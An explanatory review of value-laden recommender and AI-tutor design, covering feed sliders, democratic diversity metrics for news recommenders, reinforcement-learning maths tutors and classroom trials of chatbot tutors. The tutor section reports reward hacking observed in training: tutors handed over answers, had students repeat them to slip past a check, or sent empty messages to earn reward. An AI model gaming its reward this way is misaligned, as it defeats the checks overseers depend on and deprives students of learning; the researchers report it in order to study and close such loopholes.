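A slider lets people set how much a value counts, but it still turns the value into an amount. Suppose a woman sets tradition to −1 because she is tired of posts telling wives to obey their husbands. She also stops seeing her cousin's photographs of a new year festival. The system stored the −1 but not her reason, which it could have used to tell the two kinds of post apart. She can change the number when she notices, but not what the system counts as tradition. Nguyen makes a similar complaint about step counters.

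A written request has an advantage over sliders because it could include her reason, which a language model could apply to posts she hadn't thought of. The model still has to give each post a number, but the request remains in words she can read and revise. If the reason no longer holds, she can delete it without working out which of 19 weights it affected.

Another objection is that few people use controls, and both Carroll and colleagues and Lazar and colleagues cite research that found this. Brown replies that the finding concerns existing controls, such as buttons for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind. Those buttons often don't work, so people may have good reason to ignore them. But the experiments on better controls paid people to try them, so they don't show how many people would use them without being paid.

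Low use matters less if people can share the feeds they make. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky offers tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users, so a few enthusiasts can serve many others. But people who never open the settings still get the default feed, and somebody else has to choose its values.

The most serious objection to personal controls is that they treat moral questions as matters of taste. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) uses nearly the same instructions to have a language model predict whether a person would want to read an article and whether the person would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread in a given situation. The model gives both answers as probabilities, which is fine for forecasting opinions. But someone who thinks the theft is wrong also thinks that people who disagree are mistaken, whereas someone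 who likes cooking articles doesn't think that of people who prefer sport.

Alexandria offers the same kind of slider for "Cheerful" and "Equality". If a user turns equality down, a post about a landlord who refuses disabled tenants may disappear from her feed. The tenants have an interest in people hearing about it, but her setting doesn't reflect that interest.

One reply is that choosing what to read is different from deciding what is right. The user may campaign for disabled tenants all day and want a rest from the subject at night. Newspaper readers have always skipped pages, and few would want an editor to stop them. The argument is convincing when applied to a single reader.

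The case for giving users the feed they ask for is less convincing when everyone makes the same choice. Lazar and colleagues observe that people's values for society rarely correspond to choices one person can make. Suppose everyone in a town wants the public to know about plans to close a school, but each finds council news dull and asks to see less of it. They all get the feed they asked for, and the council closes the school before most of them have heard of the plan.

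Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone's settings can move a value from its usual level in the population, so that nobody can remove it completely. This would restrain a few people with extreme settings. But the limit depends on what other people choose, so it wouldn't help a town where most people had lowered the ranking of council posts.

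## News recommenders built on theories of democracy

The editor of a local newspaper can put a plan to close a school on the front page even if no reader has asked for council news. If a recommender selects the stories on the newspaper's website, somebody has to decide how far it should do the same. The information law scholar Natali Helberger argues in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019) that the answer depends on what democracy requires of citizens, which theorists disagree about.

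### Four models of democracy

Recommender researchers usually define diversity as dissimilarity. A common measure averages how much the items in a list differ from one another, for instance in their wording. A list containing a football report, a recipe and a horoscope would score well, but it wouldn't help anyone form an opinion about a public issue. Helberger instead starts from the purpose of diversity, and takes four accounts of that purpose from democratic theory.

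In the liberal model, a citizen's main political task is to vote. A liberal recommender follows readers' interests, lets them adjust its settings and protects their privacy. People who only want cat videos can have them, provided they can still learn about crises and, before an election, about the parties' proposals. Popular opinions may get more prominence than unpopular ones, as long as nobody deliberately excludes an opinion.

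In the participatory model, citizens take an active part in politics and put the common good before their own preferences. The recommender would show everyone the school plan, with background articles and a tone that encourages people to get involved. It would nudge a reader who reads only celebrity news to try some politics. It would also present the main political viewpoints roughly in proportion to their support in society.

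The deliberative model expects citizens to form their opinions by weighing arguments against one another. A recommender built on it gives competing views equal space, preferably in a calm tone. It can use personalisation to show readers the arguments they have missed instead of more of what they already read. If a parent has read only objections to the closure, it can show her the council's case.

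In the critical model, public debate already favours the powerful, so the recommender gives extra prominence to people who are usually left out of that debate. These might be the families of disabled pupils, who would struggle most with a longer journey. Angry and provocative articles are welcome.

A feed can therefore be good under one model and bad under another. Helberger applies this to filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their interests or opinions. Under the liberal model, a bubble may be welcome if it helps a reader become an expert on schools. Under the participatory model, bubbles are worrying if they keep some people from ever encountering certain ideas, although marginalised groups may need a space of their own before they dare to speak up. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender.

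### From the models to five metrics

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five metrics based on these models. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) put all five into the same mathematical form. Each metric measures how far the distribution of recommendations diverges from another distribution, such as that of the articles available that day.

The table shows what each metric compares and its target value under each model. "Low" means a close match, and a dash means the model has no target for that metric.

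| Metric | Compared with | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: topics | Reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration: difficulty of the text | Reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation: news events covered | Other readers' recommendations | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation: emotional tone | Available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
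| Representation: viewpoints | Available articles | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices: people from minority groups | Available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

The divergence is a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A distribution's entropy is the sum of each share times its base-2 logarithm, with the minus sign dropped. An even split between two viewpoints has an entropy of 1 bit, and a more lopsided split has less.

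Suppose half the available articles about the school support closing it and half oppose it, but 80 percent of the recommended ones support it. The average of the two distributions is 65/35, which has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 and the 80/20 split 0.722, for an average of 0.861. The divergence is 0.934 − 0.861, or about 0.07 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Vrijenhoek and colleagues report the square root, here about 0.27, because it is a distance metric.

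They also account for position, since readers often don't scroll far. An article's weight is 1 divided by its rank, so the first counts five times as much as the fifth. If the list has five articles and the only one opposing the closure comes last, its share falls from 20 to about 9 percent, and the divergence rises to 0.16 bits. If it comes first, its share is 44 percent and the divergence is only 0.003 bits.

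### What the numbers leave out

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the metrics on 2019 records from Microsoft's news site. To measure representation, they used software to find the politicians and parties that each article mentioned. An article that explains an opposition leader's argument fairly therefore counts the same as one that ridicules her. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) instead compares frames, the angles from which articles present an issue. Comparing frames could distinguish a story about the school's running costs from one about its pupils, but not a fair account of the costs from a misleading one.

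To measure alternative voices, the software counted any named person without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. That rule would include a bank manager who witnessed a fire but exclude a famous campaigner for disabled people. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this "largely oversimplified".

Divergence also has no direction, a problem that better software wouldn't solve. Suppose 20 percent of the people in the available articles belong to minority groups. A feed that raises their share to 50 percent has a divergence of 0.07 bits, as in the school example. A feed that removes them completely has a divergence of 0.11. Under the critical model, a high value is desirable, so the feed that removes minorities scores better. In the Microsoft test, a recommender that picked articles at random had the highest divergence on every metric. Vrijenhoek and colleagues note that it therefore scores best by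 critical standards, but they don't accept that random selection suits the critical model. Anyone using the metric also has to look at the shares themselves.

This criticism is possible because the theory came before the metric. The critical model is meant to get marginalised people heard, so a high score for a feed that leaves them out is plainly a mistake. Biesta's test of normative validity, whether a measure captures what people value, is easier to apply when the designers have written down what they value and why. We can also use the models to judge other designs. For example, bridging-based ranking fits the deliberative model's aim of mutual understanding, but it could bury a minority's complaint that most readers dislike.

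Recommender research rarely offers such a standard. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation. They write that, on the usual account, these systems estimate people's preferences and use them to recommend good items. The four models at least specify what the items should be good for.

### Moving a recommender toward a target

RADio only evaluates recommendations. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2025) presents NAILS, a method for changing them. It shifts the output of a newspaper's already-trained recommender toward a mix of categories that an editor has chosen.

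Take a website with four readers and two categories. The recommender gives three sports fans a 90 percent chance of choosing sport and a 10 percent chance of choosing politics, and gives the fourth reader an even chance of each. NAILS works in four steps:

1. It averages the probabilities over all readers, which gives 80 percent sport and 20 percent politics.
2. It divides the editor's target shares by these averages. If the editor wants 50/50, the results are 0.625 for sport and 2.5 for politics.
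3. It multiplies each article's probability by the number for its category, then rescales each reader's probabilities so that they add up to 1. A fan now has 69 percent sport and 31 percent politics, while the fourth reader has 20 percent sport and 80 percent politics.
4. It mixes the new probabilities with the old ones, using a setting from 0 (no change) to 1 (full change). At 0.5, a fan would have about 20 percent politics.

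Readers keep their relative preferences, and the model doesn't need retraining. But even at full strength, politics averages 43 percent in this example, below the 50 percent target, because the method rescales each reader separately. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge that it only approximates the target.

They tested it on EB-NeRD, a dataset from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet* covering more than a million readers and 125,000 articles. One target was the mix of categories in the article lists editors had made available, and the other gave every category an equal share. The table shows how far the top 10 recommendations were from each target, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and has no fixed maximum. CaliRec is an older method that adjusts one reader's list at a time.

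| | Editors' mix, all readers combined | Editors' mix, average of individual readers | Equal shares, all readers combined | Equal shares, average of individual readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommender | 0.28 | 3.80 | 1.45 | 4.87 |
| NAILS | 0.05 | 3.42 | 0.07 | 3.16 |
| CaliRec | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

NAILS came close to both targets across all readers, but most of the mismatch in individual lists remained. A newspaper could therefore reach its target for politics while some sports fans saw hardly any political news. That may suit a publisher who cares about the overall mix, but it wouldn't satisfy the participatory model, in which the fans need to know about the school too.

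Kruse and colleagues measured accuracy by how often the recommender ranked a clicked article above one the reader hadn't clicked. Random guessing would score 0.5. Moving toward the editors' mix slightly improved accuracy, while moving toward equal shares generally reduced it. All the results were between roughly 0.58 and 0.62, so the largest loss was at most about four percentage points. However, the test used past clicks, and readers might respond differently to a changed website.

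Neither target came from a theory of democracy. The first rests on the assumption that editors want to promote what they made available. The second gives entertainment as much space as news, but the deliberative model requires equality between viewpoints, not topics.

### Recommenders in working newsrooms

*Ekstra Bladet* already uses recommenders on its website, and Kruse, who developed the first large-scale ones there, says they serve millions of users every day. But the NAILS paper leaves live testing to future work. Recommenders can probably reflect editorial values without losing much accuracy. In *Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems*, Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025) report that the best entries in a 2024 contest using the newspaper's data had similar accuracy but scored very differently on measures of other qualities.

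Turning the newspaper's values into metrics was difficult. Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, describes four workshops with its editorial, technical and business staff. Participants first defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, such as politics and business, as opposed to soft news, such as celebrities. When they saw the resulting graphs, they rejected this definition, because newsworthiness depends on the moment. Drones had long been a niche topic, until people spotted Russian drones over Copenhagen and any story about them became breaking news. A recommender with a fixed list of niche topics would have kept treating drones as niche. Somebody could update the list by hand, but one participant said that nobody at *Ekstra Bladet* would do that.

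The participants mostly read the graphs correctly but didn't feel able to act on them. One asked what an editor could do if a number was too low. Some had never discussed such matters with colleagues from the other department before.

Public broadcasters have a clearer duty to serve democracy, and Helberger considers them the most likely to use a deliberative recommender. Vrijenhoek interviewed staff at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and found no shared definition of diversity. Swedish public radio has introduced a recommender meant to reflect journalistic values, and *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026) reports observations of how it affected news work there.

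### Who chooses the target

All these methods leave the choice of target to the news organisation. Vrijenhoek thinks this is unavoidable, because the right model depends on an organisation's mission. But an editor could choose the liberal model because it sells advertisements and then present the resulting metrics as a commitment to democracy. Vrijenhoek concedes that a recommender can reflect editors' choices without benefiting society. The workshops included no readers, and some participants said they weren't responsible for whether readers encountered a range of politicians.

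Newspapers have always made such choices, and readers who dislike one newspaper can try another. A published target also makes the choice easier to dispute than an editor's instinct does. Helberger considers this openness essential under the participatory model, because the community has to be able to hold the newspaper to account, and under the deliberative model, because readers might otherwise assume they had seen every important side of a debate.

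The range of models may be too narrow. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that researchers draw mainly on liberal and deliberative theories and often ignore agonism, which treats conflict as a permanent part of politics. Vrijenhoek and colleagues' critical model includes the similar idea that people should see those who disagree with them as adversaries rather than enemies.

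A harder problem is that three of the five metrics compare recommendations with the newspaper's own articles. If the newspaper never interviews disabled tenants, these metrics won't detect that they are missing from its recommendations. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using an outside standard, such as other publishers' coverage or the distribution of political parties in government. This would reveal some of the newspaper's omissions, but the choice of standard again depends on the model of democracy. Party shares suit the participatory model, which aims for proportional representation, but are much less useful for the critical model, which gives priority to people who may have no party representing them.

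## Training an AI tutor by reward

Designers of AI tutors also need a standard for how much help is good for a student, and teachers and researchers disagree about it. Too little help leaves the student stuck, while too much lets the student reach right answers without the thinking that would have taught them something. The learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007.

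The timing of help matters as well as the amount. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reviews research on impasses, the points at which a student can't find the next step. Human tutors' explanations worked better after an impasse than before it. Confusion can help students learn if they resolve it, but it does harm if it lasts until they are frustrated or bored.

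According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, Koedinger and Aleven propose finding the best level of help by experiment, given the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows. Somebody still has to choose the goal. Two projects at ETH Zurich trained tutors by reinforcement learning, so the researchers had to express the goal as a number.

### Rewarding a solved problem

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor called TutorRL. Its student was another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, because thousands of practice lessons with children would be slow and expensive. The researchers picked 10,000 mathematics problems that the student model solved between 1 and 60 percent of the time on its own. Tutor and student discussed a problem for up to 16 turns. The student then answered the same problem eight times with the whole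 conversation in its context, and the share of correct answers was the solve rate.

To discourage the tutor from simply giving the answer, the researchers added LLM judges, language models that score text against written criteria. Some judges checked whether the tutor had revealed too much. Others checked its style, for instance whether its messages were short and the student did most of the talking. The reward, apart from small adjustments for format and length, was:

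r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

Here r_sol is the solve rate, r_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise, and λ is a penalty the researchers choose. The reward is the solve rate, minus λ if any judge rejects the conversation.

Suppose telling a student the answer leads to a solve rate of 0.9 and guiding the student leads to 0.6. If the judges reject the first conversation and accept the second, the rewards are 0.9 − λ and 0.6. When λ is 0.2, telling earns the higher reward, 0.7 compared with 0.6. Guiding earns the higher reward when λ is above 0.3.

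A harder problem needs a larger penalty. If guiding earns only 0.2, λ has to exceed 0.7. The penalty also has to be larger if the judges miss violations. In the first example, if they overlook a quarter of the conversations in which the tutor tells, the average reward for telling is 0.9 − 0.75λ, and λ has to exceed 0.4. The penalty sets how many points of solve rate offset a breach of the teaching rules, much as a feed's weights set how many likes equal one reply.

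During training, the tutor held eight separate conversations about each problem. The table shows the results on 500 new problems. A different model judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
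| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away nearly every solution. The student solved about 25 percent of the problems alone and about 61 percent with the tutor, a rise of 36 points. Copying the tutor's solutions would produce roughly the same result, since the untrained tutor model could solve 66 percent of the problems by itself.

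A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leaks and lowered the solve rate by about five points. With a penalty of 1.5, the tutor leaked far less than it had before training and raised the solve rate almost twice as much. The results did not change steadily between these two penalties, perhaps because of chance differences between training runs.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe student success and good teaching as a trade-off. Their test creates part of that trade-off, because it counts a student who copies the answer from the conversation as having solved the problem. Google's LearnLM 2.0 leaked only 0.9 percent of solutions but raised the solve rate by just 4.3 points. The researchers suggest that it may give too little direct guidance when students need it. That may be right, but its students also had fewer leaked answers to copy, which would also limit the gain in solve rate.

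A solve rate can detect a wrong final answer, but neither set of judges' instructions included checking whether the tutor's mathematics was right. One of the paper's own examples of good guidance contains such an error. In the problem, a student presses the square root key on a calculator instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the intended answer was 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor led its student to 81, said that 81 would have been the correct answer, and added that it wasn't giving the answer away. In an example of bad teaching, another model reached 6,561 but did all the work itself.

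### Testing what the student can do alone

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, October 2026) presented a successor called EDUARDO, with the same student model but a different measure of that model's learning.

The student now takes its final test on a problem it hasn't discussed, so remembering the first answer doesn't help. The researchers used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite each problem with new numbers or a new story. For example, a student that has discussed the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, has to find the sum for 34,034, which is 50.

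The test also replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's own messages visible. The student can no longer read a method the tutor stated, but it can reuse a plan it wrote itself, such as trying to divide by 2, then 3, then 5.

The student attempts the new problem 16 times without tutoring and 16 times after the conversation. The gain is the improvement as a share of the maximum possible. A student who goes from 4 correct attempts to 10 has improved by 6 out of a possible 12, for a gain of 0.5.

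Finally, a language model judges whether each conversation passes two gates. A tutor fails the correctness gate if it makes a mathematical error or never addresses a student's error. It fails the solution handover gate if it gives the student the answer, leaves only trivial work, or names the key method before the student has tried anything. This applies even when a hint is phrased as a question, since asking what you get when you factor out *x* tells the student to factor out *x*. However, the tutor may name a method after an attempt, or demonstrate it on a different example.

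A conversation that fails either gate always scores −0.2. One that passes both scores the student's gain, minus a deduction if the tutor's messages or private reasoning run too long. A larger gain therefore can't make up for a handover, and the researchers could use the same settings for every size of model.

### Why the tutor kept giving answers away

Telling no longer raises the student's score on the new test, so the handover gate might seem unnecessary. Macina and colleagues checked this by training their smallest tutor, which has 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), several times, leaving out a different part of the method each time. In the last column, a scoring model compares the tutor's reply with what a human teacher wrote at the same point in a recorded lesson.

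| Training method | Simulated gain | Conversations with handover | Preferred to the human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away solutions in 61 percent of conversations instead of 31 percent, while the measured gain hardly changed. The simulated student improved about as much from copying an answer as from building it. Giving the answer earned the tutor no extra reward but also brought no penalty, and Macina and colleagues note that training does not remove a behavior that goes unpenalized.

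The 13 percent in the last row is misleadingly low because that tutor often used up its length limit on private reasoning. As a result, 27 percent of its messages reached the student empty and couldn't reveal a solution. Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences in gain mean little. The doubling of handovers is too large for the choice of test problems to explain, but nobody has repeated the comparison at other sizes. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, handed over solutions in 9 percent of conversations both before and after training.

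How often a tutor is judged to give away the solution also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Under EDUARDO's stricter definition, a TutorRL model gave away the solution in 83 percent of conversations, and the model it was trained from did so in 93 percent. In the earlier paper, the rate for that starting model was 29.3 percent. The tests differed in other ways too, but a tutor that names the method in its first message can pass under the earlier definition and fail under EDUARDO's.

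The researchers found further loopholes during development. Some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer remained in the student's messages even when the tutor's words were hidden. Others sent empty messages and were rewarded for progress the student made unaided. The final correctness gate also fails tutors that dictate words for the student to repeat or never engage with the problem.

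### What the tutor learned to do

Macina and colleagues sorted the largest tutor's actions into 13 types to see how its teaching had changed. The types come from *When Help is Unhelpful* by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, which introduces TutorMoments, a benchmark built from recordings of real tutoring sessions. The benchmark stops a session at an important moment and lets an AI tutor continue it with a simulated student.

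| Type of action | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions toward an answer | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praise, check-ins and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

After training, the tutor explained and supplied answers much less often, as expected with a handover gate. It also asked for justification more often, which is more interesting because no part of the reward was for doing so. In one lesson, Katie's sequence grows by 2 each time and Tom's doubles. The untrained tutor explained why only Katie's was arithmetic and told the student which answer to click. The trained tutor asked for the key difference between the sequences, and the student explained it.

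Hiding the tutor's words makes such questions useful, since only reasoning that the student writes down is still available at the test. But the tutor may not have learned this from the reward alone. Its instructions during training already included the claim that students remember best what they work out and "put into their own words", so training may have strengthened a habit that the instructions suggested.

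Guiding questions increased more, but this is a mixed result because Zhang and colleagues define them as questions that lead a student toward a particular answer without asking for independent reasoning. The handover gate was meant to discourage the most leading of these, but a tutor can still ask for the second term of a sequence, then the rule, then the third term, and leave the student little to decide.

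The tutor's requests for independent work fell to zero, even though its reward depended on how well students did alone. A teacher who has helped with two problems may step back on the third to see how the student copes and to get the student used to working without help. The benefits appear over several problems, but each of EDUARDO's training conversations covered only one, so the tutor stopped stepping back.

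Encouragement was already so rare that training had little to remove, and it stayed rare because the reward did not favour it. Independent work behaved like the omitted goods in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because it takes up turns the tutor could spend on questions.

### How far a simulated student can stand in for a real one

Neither project tested its tutor on real students, so "gain" in both means a change in what a language model writes. Llama's parameters stayed fixed throughout, and only a change in its input text could make it do better after a lesson. Unlike a real student, it also did not forget over time.

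This makes hiding the tutor's words more drastic than taking away a student's notes. A child who listens to a good explanation may remember some of it the next day without having written anything. EDUARDO's student can't, so an explanation has value only if it leads the student to write something useful. The researchers chose this design because studies find that people learn more from what they produce than from what they passively receive. But this doesn't mean people learn nothing from explanations, and research on impasses suggests that a well-timed explanation can be very effective.

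The simulated students' mistakes may also be unrealistic. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models predict students' next messages in real online mathematics lessons. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1, using a prompt adapted from TutorRL's, produced the same error only about 2 percent of the time. Models trained on real lessons did better, but the best reached only 8 percent.

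Predicting one child's exact mistake is a demanding test, since another child in the same position might have made a different one. Macina and colleagues also used problems that their student model, Llama, gets wrong, rather than asking it to act confused, so the tutor had to deal with actual errors. They acknowledge that a language model still lacks a child's limited working memory, feelings and typical misconceptions, and that a tutor may become too specialised in one model's weaknesses.

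Leaving out students' feelings is a serious flaw in a study of how much help to give. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive and emotionally flat. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their simulated students learned unnaturally well, even though the simulations were given a description of a real student and the transcript of the original lesson. A simulated student that never gets discouraged can't show when a struggle has stopped being useful, so a tutor trained on it isn't rewarded for recognizing that point.

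*StudentSim* trains each simulated student on one real learner's records and checks how well it matches other records from the same learner. This should make the simulated errors more realistic, but experiments with real students are needed to test whether a simulated student responds to a hint as the real learner would. Adak and colleagues point out in their survey that a simulated student valid for one purpose may not be valid for another.

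The simulated gain also barely separates good tutors from bad ones. Competent tutors scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and two that gave away most solutions scored 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues accept that it is a weak way to rank tutors and rely on outside benchmarks instead. On one of these, a scoring model rated the largest EDUARDO tutor's reply above the human teacher's 89 percent of the time. But the three researchers helped create that scoring model and trained it to rate guidance above answers. The result confirms that the tutor guides students, but it is weak evidence of how much they learn.

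### Better tests and teachers' reasons

Teachers can say why a student needs help at one moment and a challenge at another. For TutorMoments, 27 experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts and described such moments in their own words. In one, a student starting a new problem said they didn't need help, but the tutor led them through every step. A teacher objected that this took away the student's chance to make sense of the problem and the tutor's chance to find out what the student understood.

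The student's remark was a normative reason for the tutor to step back. If the student had said "I'm lost", the same guiding questions might have been good teaching. Ai2, the research institute that released the benchmark, describes good tutoring as judging what a particular student needs at that point, rather than as one fixed behaviour.

EDUARDO's rules include a few reasons of this kind. For example, the tutor may name a method once the student has tried something, because an attempt shows that the student has begun to think about the problem. But the training procedure receives the judge's verdict only as a pass or fail, so a tutor that names the method too early out of carelessness gets the same −0.2 as one that does so because the student is about to give up.

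The best defence of this approach is that a tutor can act on reasons without being given them. A crude reward can still produce a model that asks good questions, and those questions help the student however the model learned to ask them. EDUARDO's tutor also reads the whole conversation before it replies, so it can respond to a remark that no designer anticipated. The weakness is that training gives the tutor no guidance on facts that never affected the reward. For example, Llama doesn't get tired or worry about tomorrow's exam, so training doesn't teach the tutor how to respond to a student who does.

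Designers can also describe the considerations directly. Macina and colleagues tested tutors on TutorMoments, first with only a general request to teach well, then with instructions explaining when to support a student, when to demand more and how help can become excessive. The rigour score below is the share of moments suited to a challenge in which the tutor gave one without helping too much.

| Tutor | Rigour score with the general request | Rigour score with the detailed instructions |
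|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO, 27 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| The same model before EDUARDO training | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

Written instructions alone improved the untrained model more than EDUARDO's training did, and the two together worked better still. But with only the general request, EDUARDO scored highest of all the tutors tested for giving support and avoiding excessive help. It also used far less private reasoning than the others, which matters when a student is waiting for a reply.

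The comparison makes the instructions look more effective than they are, because they described what the benchmark rewards. Rigour is also hard to score reliably. The best automatic scorer in Zhang and colleagues' trials found only 55 percent of the cases in which teachers had seen a tutor push for rigour.

The benchmark loses some of what the teachers wrote. Their comments average 82 words, but the researchers reduced each moment to a single label by majority vote, either "scaffolding" (support) or "rigour". When several teachers judged a moment, they were unanimous 68 percent of the time on whether it called for support and 63 percent of the time on whether it called for rigour. Zhang and colleagues think some of the disagreement reflects differences in professional judgement, and some arises because teachers had slightly different points in the lesson in mind. If teachers all notice that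 a student is hesitating but disagree about whether to wait, the label records only the majority view and omits what they disagreed about.

Some of EDUARDO's omissions look easier to repair than others. Longer training lessons, in which the tutor's help on one problem affects how the student handles the next, could make the student's independent work increase the tutor's reward. Designers could also write the principle in directly. The title of *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) describes a tutor that "escalates and fades on what the learner does".

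Encouragement is harder to add. Macina and colleagues suggest training for several objectives at once, which would mean deciding how much learning gain to trade for encouragement. A simulated student that never gets discouraged provides no evidence for that decision.

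## Classroom trials of AI tutors

Unlike trials with simulated students, trials with human learners can test whether people still know how to solve a problem after the tutor is gone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports such a trial, conducted in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school.

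Students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and then they took an exam without laptops or books. Every exam question tested the same concept as one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short instruction to help with the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt containing teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution.

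During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group, and the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower. The team's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the underlying scores, out of 100 and adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

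| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The evidence that GPT Base did harm is stronger than the evidence for how much. The 95 percent confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 10 points, and the simpler, preregistered comparison puts it at 3.5 points, or about 11 percent. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points worse than the control group to 2 points better.

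### Why practice scores misled

A practice score measures how well a student performs with a chatbot's help. Using that score as a proxy for learning would have ranked GPT Base above textbooks, even though students who used GPT Base learned less.

GPT Base was also right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. Bastani and colleagues found that its errors in reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. If GPT Base had harmed students by teaching them wrong methods, they should have done worst on the exam questions that matched the problems it most often got wrong. Students also failed to catch simple arithmetic errors. The researchers conclude that students mostly copied the answers without working through them, so a more accurate chatbot could do the same harm.

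Practice scores can mislead even when students make an effort, as they did in the GPT Tutor group. These students sent more messages than the GPT Base group and spent 13 percent longer with the chatbot. By the fourth session, they most often began by proposing their own answer. Their practice scores more than doubled, yet they did no better on the exam than students with textbooks. One reason may be that GPT Tutor told them whether an answer was correct, so they could keep trying until it was. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing can mislead in the same way, because a correct answer raises its estimate of mastery whether the student worked it out or copied it.

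Asking students wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In a survey after each exam, the GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less or performed worse than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had performed better. In return for AI help, the GPT Base group was willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group almost four more. A company that relied on user surveys would have concluded that its customers were satisfied. The chatbots also seemed to make results more equal, because they narrowed the gap between strong and weak students in practice, but on the exam the gap was as wide as in the control group.

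The trial covered one subject at one school, and each exam came straight after practice. In an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, stressed that they had tested a single tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering".

### What happens when the help stops

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 354 American adults online to solve fraction problems. For the first 12 problems, some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the solutions and didn't make mistakes. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

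Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying. The AI group kept 185 of its 191 members and the control group only 120 of 163, so the control group had probably lost more of its weakest members.

A second experiment, with 667 recruits, fixed this with a short test before anyone had help. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the final problems against 77 percent for the other group. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but not significantly so. Most of the harm was among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had similar scores at the start, but they chose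 how to use the chatbot, so some other difference between them could explain the result. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension with 201 recruits, the AI group again solved fewer of the final questions (76 percent against 89) and skipped more (8 percent against 1).

Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence and suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. But participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, and the session lasted only about 15 minutes. A student who needs to pass a course might persist longer.

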